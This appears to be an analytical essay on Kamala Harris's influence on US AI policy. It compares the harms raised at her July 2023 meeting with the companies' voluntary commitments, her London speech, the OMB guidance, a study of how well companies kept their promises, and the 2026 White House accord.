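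Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University who studies technology and work, said it was disappointing that people with a financial stake in AI had been at the forefront of the White House's announcements. Corporate leaders should be part of the conversation, she said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public on the day of the commitments, "but they should not be leading the conversation." NPR reported that the White House had also been holding listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders.

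The sessions partly answer Ajunwa's criticism, because none of the seven companies was on the guest list for any of them. But she was talking about announcements, and she was right about those. The companies had weeks of talks with the White House, which ended in an agreed text and an event with the president, while the groups that met Harris had one meeting. Givens began her remarks there by saying that she knew they were short on time.

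## Did her focus on present-day harms shape the commitments and later policy?

There appears to be no public evidence that Harris's July meeting changed what the companies promised. The White House had been working on the commitments since at least early June, and the final text addressed only some of the harms her guests described. Her concern with present-day harms is easier to see in the policies she announced in London that November, although work on the most important of these, the rules for federal agencies, had also begun before the July meeting.

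### The harms and the promises

The table sets the harms that came up on 12 July against the text that the companies agreed to nine days later.

| Harm raised on 12 July | What the companies promised | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scams using cloned voices | Watermarks or records of origin for AI-made audio and images, and tools for checking a clip | Covers only new, more powerful models, and does not stop a call |
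| Biased hiring tools | Tests for bias, public reports on fairness, research on discrimination | Existing hiring tools fall outside the scope clause, and the research promise names no measurable action |
| Automated monitoring of workers | Nothing | The whole subject |
| Job losses | Support for training students and workers | Anything about layoffs or the quality of jobs |
| AI in policing and public benefits | Nothing | The whole subject |

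The watermarking promise would have helped against scams mostly after the fact. A bank or a police officer with a recording could have run it through a company's checking tool, but someone who answers the phone and hears what sounds like a grandchild asking for money has no time to do that. Each tool also only had to recognize its own company's output, so a scammer could avoid detection by using software from a company other than the seven that signed.

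The promises on testing and reporting were indirectly useful for hiring, because a vendor building a screening tool on a later frontier model could have first read the developer's report on fairness and bias. But nobody promised to test the screening tool itself, where the discrimination in Wiley's example had occurred.

The omission of worker monitoring is harder to explain by which companies took part. Most of the seven mainly built software, but Amazon also runs one of the largest warehouse workforces in the country, and its promises covered its AI models, not how it managed its staff. Members of Congress were already working on the subject, and one of the bills that Axios contrasted with the commitments was called the No Robot Bosses Act. Harris had also publicly raised concerns nine days earlier about two of the four omissions on Axios's list, privacy rights and jobs.

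The companies were more specific about catastrophic risks, such as weapons, hacking and self-replication, than about societal risks. For weapons and hacking, the red-teaming promise describes what testers should look for, such as whether a model makes a weapon easier to design. For societal risks, it only gives bias and discrimination as examples.

### Whether the meeting came too late

Zients had said by 9 June that companies were coming forward with commitments, more than a month before Harris met the civil society leaders. Events before the July meeting can also explain the references to bias. The Blueprint had covered algorithmic discrimination since October 2022, and Biden and Harris had raised civil rights with the four chief executives in May.

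The White House's *FACT SHEET* for Harris's November 2023 trip to London traces the commitments to her May meeting. It says only that the July meeting was held to discuss risks and "underscore" that innovation and consumer protection were compatible. It mentions no changes won by the July attendees, though it would have been a natural place to do so.

The September 2023 round is a better test because the administration had by then had two months to act on what it heard. It revised the text but added nothing on worker monitoring, still left out models already on the market and, if anything, loosened the promise to test for bias. If the July meeting had strongly influenced the drafters, the revision should have been different.

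Harris may still have pressed internally for the language on bias before July, but nobody outside the White House can check that without an earlier draft of the commitments.

### The London speech

Harris made her fullest case for taking present-day harms seriously at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she was to join Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with the dangers people usually call existential, naming AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said these dangers were profound and demanded global action.

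She then argued that other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential." She gave four examples:

- an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes
- a young father wrongfully imprisoned because of biased face recognition
- people who cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-enabled disinformation

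After the first example, Harris asked, "is that not existential for him?" She concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk," from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

Some of her examples echoed the July meeting, where her guests had talked about deepfakes and police use of AI. But her examples did not include biased hiring or warehouse monitoring, two of the three harms the White House had publicized after that meeting.

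The speech also shows that the commitments had little to do with this argument. Harris said they ranged from reporting vulnerabilities in AI models to keeping the models secure from bad actors, which are both security promises. She did not mention the commitments on bias, research or watermarking, even though she had just spent several minutes on harms to individuals. She called the commitments a "minimum" baseline and an initial step, and warned that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing.

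Two supporters praised her work on AI during the 2024 campaign. David E. Harris, who teaches at UC Berkeley's business school, told FedScoop that she had linked the debates over current and future harms, which are often separate, and that "few leaders" had "walked that tightrope so effectively." He was less confident that she would take positions the big AI companies opposed. Lisa Gilbert, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, credited her with getting officials to focus on protections for ordinary Americans who deal with AI.

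There is a reasonable case against calling present-day harms existential. Harris herself had just explained that threats are called existential because they could "endanger the very existence of humanity." A patient can appeal a cancelled health plan, and a court can free a man whom the police wrongly identified, though neither gets the lost time back. An engineered pandemic would harm far more people and could not be undone, and these are the main reasons to spend heavily on preventing it. Using the same word for both makes those reasons easier to overlook. Givens had raised the opposite worry with Harris in July, that long-term risks would draw officials away from the harm AI was already doing to people.

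The administration doesn't appear to have neglected either side much that week. Biden's executive order required AI developers to give the government their safety test results and set up a program for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute that would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write guidance on watermarking and algorithmic discrimination. Her broad definition of safety worked while the government was adding programs, but it didn't help officials decide what to cut.

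### What Harris announced in November 2023

The draft OMB guidance on how federal agencies could use AI was the closest match to anything the July visitors had requested. According to the White House fact sheet, it would require agencies to:

- assess the impact of AI systems
- monitor and reduce their risks
- train the people operating them
- notify and consult the public
- give people a way to appeal harms

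These safeguards would apply to uses that affect people's rights and safety, in areas including employment, health, federal benefits and policing. The draft drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as Givens had asked in her first request.

The fact sheet describes a policy that did not include everything she wanted. It covers how agencies use AI but not how they develop, buy or fund it, and the fact sheet promises them no new resources. Under a separate item, which came closer to her wish for a policy that other governments might copy, the State Department would work with the 38 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition on a pledge covering how governments develop, buy and use AI.

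OMB was already preparing the guidance at the time of the July meeting, so the meeting should not be credited with it. Givens and OMB probably had similar ideas because both had started from the Blueprint. The meeting may have affected details or helped keep the subject a priority.

The work on robocalls addressed fraud more directly than the watermarking promise did. The White House planned a virtual hackathon where company teams would compete to build AI models that detect and block unwanted calls and texts, especially those using cloned voices. The models could use data about the call as well as the sound of the voice, and could hang up early or warn the person during the call. Unlike watermarking, this approach doesn't depend on the scammer using a product from a company that has made a promise. AARP had raised the same problem in July, and the fact sheet names older people as particular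 victims. AARP may therefore have influenced the plan, but the White House did not say where the idea came from.

Harris's strongest claim to credit was for the philanthropic funding. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, had pledged more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest, and Harris said they had done so "in response to my call." Their five priorities included protecting democracy and rights, making AI more transparent and helping workers through the changes AI would bring. The voluntary commitments had not covered labor. The foundations could also continue their work regardless of who won the next election.

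The government policies were more vulnerable to a change of administration. OMB completed its guidance in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, and Harris presented it to reporters. Trump rescinded the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and that April his OMB replaced the guidance with a new memorandum, M-25-21. The replacement kept testing before use, impact assessments and a route to appeal for "high-impact" AI, but dropped the instruction that agencies look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Trump administration thus kept many of the procedures and institutions but dropped much of what addressed the concerns of Harris's July guests.

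### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on their 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, so a zero could mean that it hadn't done so or just hadn't published evidence of it.

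The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September.

Companies averaged 55% on research into societal risks, the promise closest to Harris's July agenda. Their average for protecting model weights was much lower. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it scores Palantir at zero in the first and 100% in the second.

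The scores don't show that the companies took social harms more seriously than security. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights, and they had never promised to. None of the four indicators in the societal-risk score is about bias. The researchers took them from a sentence in which the companies "commit generally" to trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and protecting children. That sentence doesn't mention discrimination, although the heading above it does. A company could therefore have scored 100% on societal risk without doing any research on bias.

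The points were also fairly easy to earn. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues wrote that such vague wording made them question whether commitments this broad meant anything.

Two other indicators in the study are more informative about bias. Seven of the 16 companies had reported on the societal risks of their models, a category that includes effects on fairness. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the four July signatories among them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that their red-teaming covered every danger on the list, including bias. This second indicator gave no partial credit, so a company could have tested thoroughly for discrimination and still failed because it left out radiological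 weapons.

Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, but companies that made no audio or visual models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which is still a good result on the promise most relevant to fraud. The score measures whether companies had built the marks and tools, but it doesn't measure whether people lost less money to scammers.

The study also cannot show that the promises caused any of this. For example, all 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but they had an obvious commercial reason to do so anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish regular reports, partly so that outsiders can tell what a company changed because of its promise.

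### The 2026 accord and Harris's response

Trump's own agreement with AI companies, made on 29 September 2026, seems to have dropped present-day harms entirely. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes four practices. Companies should track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models' alignment and block them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run these controls, an outside auditor should verify them, and an independent board committee should oversee the work.

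Neither Duball nor Deutscher reports any promise on bias, fraud or the monitoring of workers. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way, by requiring checks by an outside auditor, but the auditor would check for a narrower set of dangers. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the FTC, the agency most concerned with consumer fraud and deception.

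Much of the work on present-day harms has moved to the states. Duball reports that state legislatures are focusing on chatbots and automated decision-making, which can include hiring tools.

Harris's own emphasis had also changed by the time she spoke at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul on 14 October. In *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances*, Harris (2026) listed bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control as the existential risks of AI. This time she used "existential" in its usual sense and did not extend it to people harmed by a faulty algorithm. Later in the speech, she included privacy and equal access to opportunity among the things that guardrails should guarantee.

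She also said that she had called for "a slowdown of frontier AI development." In July 2023 she had told the civil society leaders that the government should not slow down innovation that improves people's lives. The two views are compatible because the slowdown is meant for the most advanced models, but calling for one is very different from the "false choice" argument that safety and speed did not have to conflict.

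Harris told the audience that her work had "helped secure" the 2023 commitments, a more modest claim than some of her supporters had made during the campaign. She added that the commitments had become the basis of safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If she is right, the part of the commitments that lasted was mostly about frontier models, which are also the focus of California's SB 53.

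She considered the new accord "not very different" from the old one, except that her administration had seen its own commitments as a starting point. That distinction applies more to Trump, who opposes federal legislation, than to some of those who signed, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the signing that "this is a start."

Harris wanted Washington to require "robust oversight," independent monitoring and testing, transparency, and an emergency shut-off rather than rely on self-policing. She also wanted the United States to work with its allies and China to slow AI development and adopt global testing standards. The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026) quoted her as saying that AI developers had to be "at the table" too, and noted that she was considering another run for president.

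NewsRadio WFLA's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026) went further, reporting that she had proposed a federal oversight entity and a treaty. The station tagged the item as AI-assisted, and the item relied partly on a Forbes report. Harris's own call for required oversight and global standards is compatible with both proposals, but it is less specific about who would oversee AI and whether countries would have to sign an agreement.
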